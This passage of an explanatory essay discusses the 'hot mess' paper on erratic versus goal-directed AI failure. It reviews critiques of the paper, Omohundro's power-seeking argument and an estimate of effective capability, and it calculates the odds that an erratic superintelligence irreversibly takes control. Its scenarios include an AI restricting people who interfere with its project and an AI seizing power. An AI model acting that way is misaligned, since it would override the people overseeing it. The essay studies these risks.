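One of the researchers replied that the paper's original term, "incoherence", had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for superintelligence. The team later adopted the narrower term. Another commenter noted that varied behaviour can be the best strategy. A good poker player, for example, bluffs unpredictably but always wants to win.

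Another possible explanation for the finding about longer reasoning is that it reflects the questions more than the models. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can.

The experiments are better evidence about how current models fail at tasks than about whether a future one would have a lasting goal. Every task had a correct answer, and Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't easily measure open-ended or hidden goals. They also share Russell's worry about machines with the wrong objectives, warning that if developers train a model towards one, the resulting consistent errors could come to outweigh its other errors as it becomes more capable.

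### Control by an erratic superintelligence

An erratic superintelligence would be less likely to carry out a long plan to take power. Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to protect its power supply because it will still want to play chess tomorrow. An agent whose goals changed every few hours would have much less reason to protect any of them, and might undo its own work. In a blog post about their paper, Hägele and colleagues expect failures that look more like industrial accidents. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown.

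An erratic superintelligence could still be powerful. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, has suggested that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it uses coherently, according to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. By that rule, an agent with a thousand times a person's capability that used only 5% of it coherently would be 50 times as effective as a perfectly coherent person. Humans have no single goal and often abandon their plans, but they still control chickens.

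A superintelligence could also be only so erratic, since it could hardly outperform large teams of experts if it kept losing track of its task. It could also check its own work. Hägele and colleagues found that variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, though an agent can't average actions it can't undo.

An agent could pursue each project steadily without having any goal that lasts beyond it. A builder may spend three years on one client's house and then build something completely different for another. A superintelligence like this might restrict people who interfered with its current project, but it would no longer have that reason to restrict them once the project ended.

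The end of a project would help people only if they could recover from what the agent had already done. Suppose an erratic superintelligence had a 1% chance each year of taking control irreversibly. The chance that it would do so within 50 years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, but someone who watched it for the first ten years would have a 90% chance of seeing no takeover.
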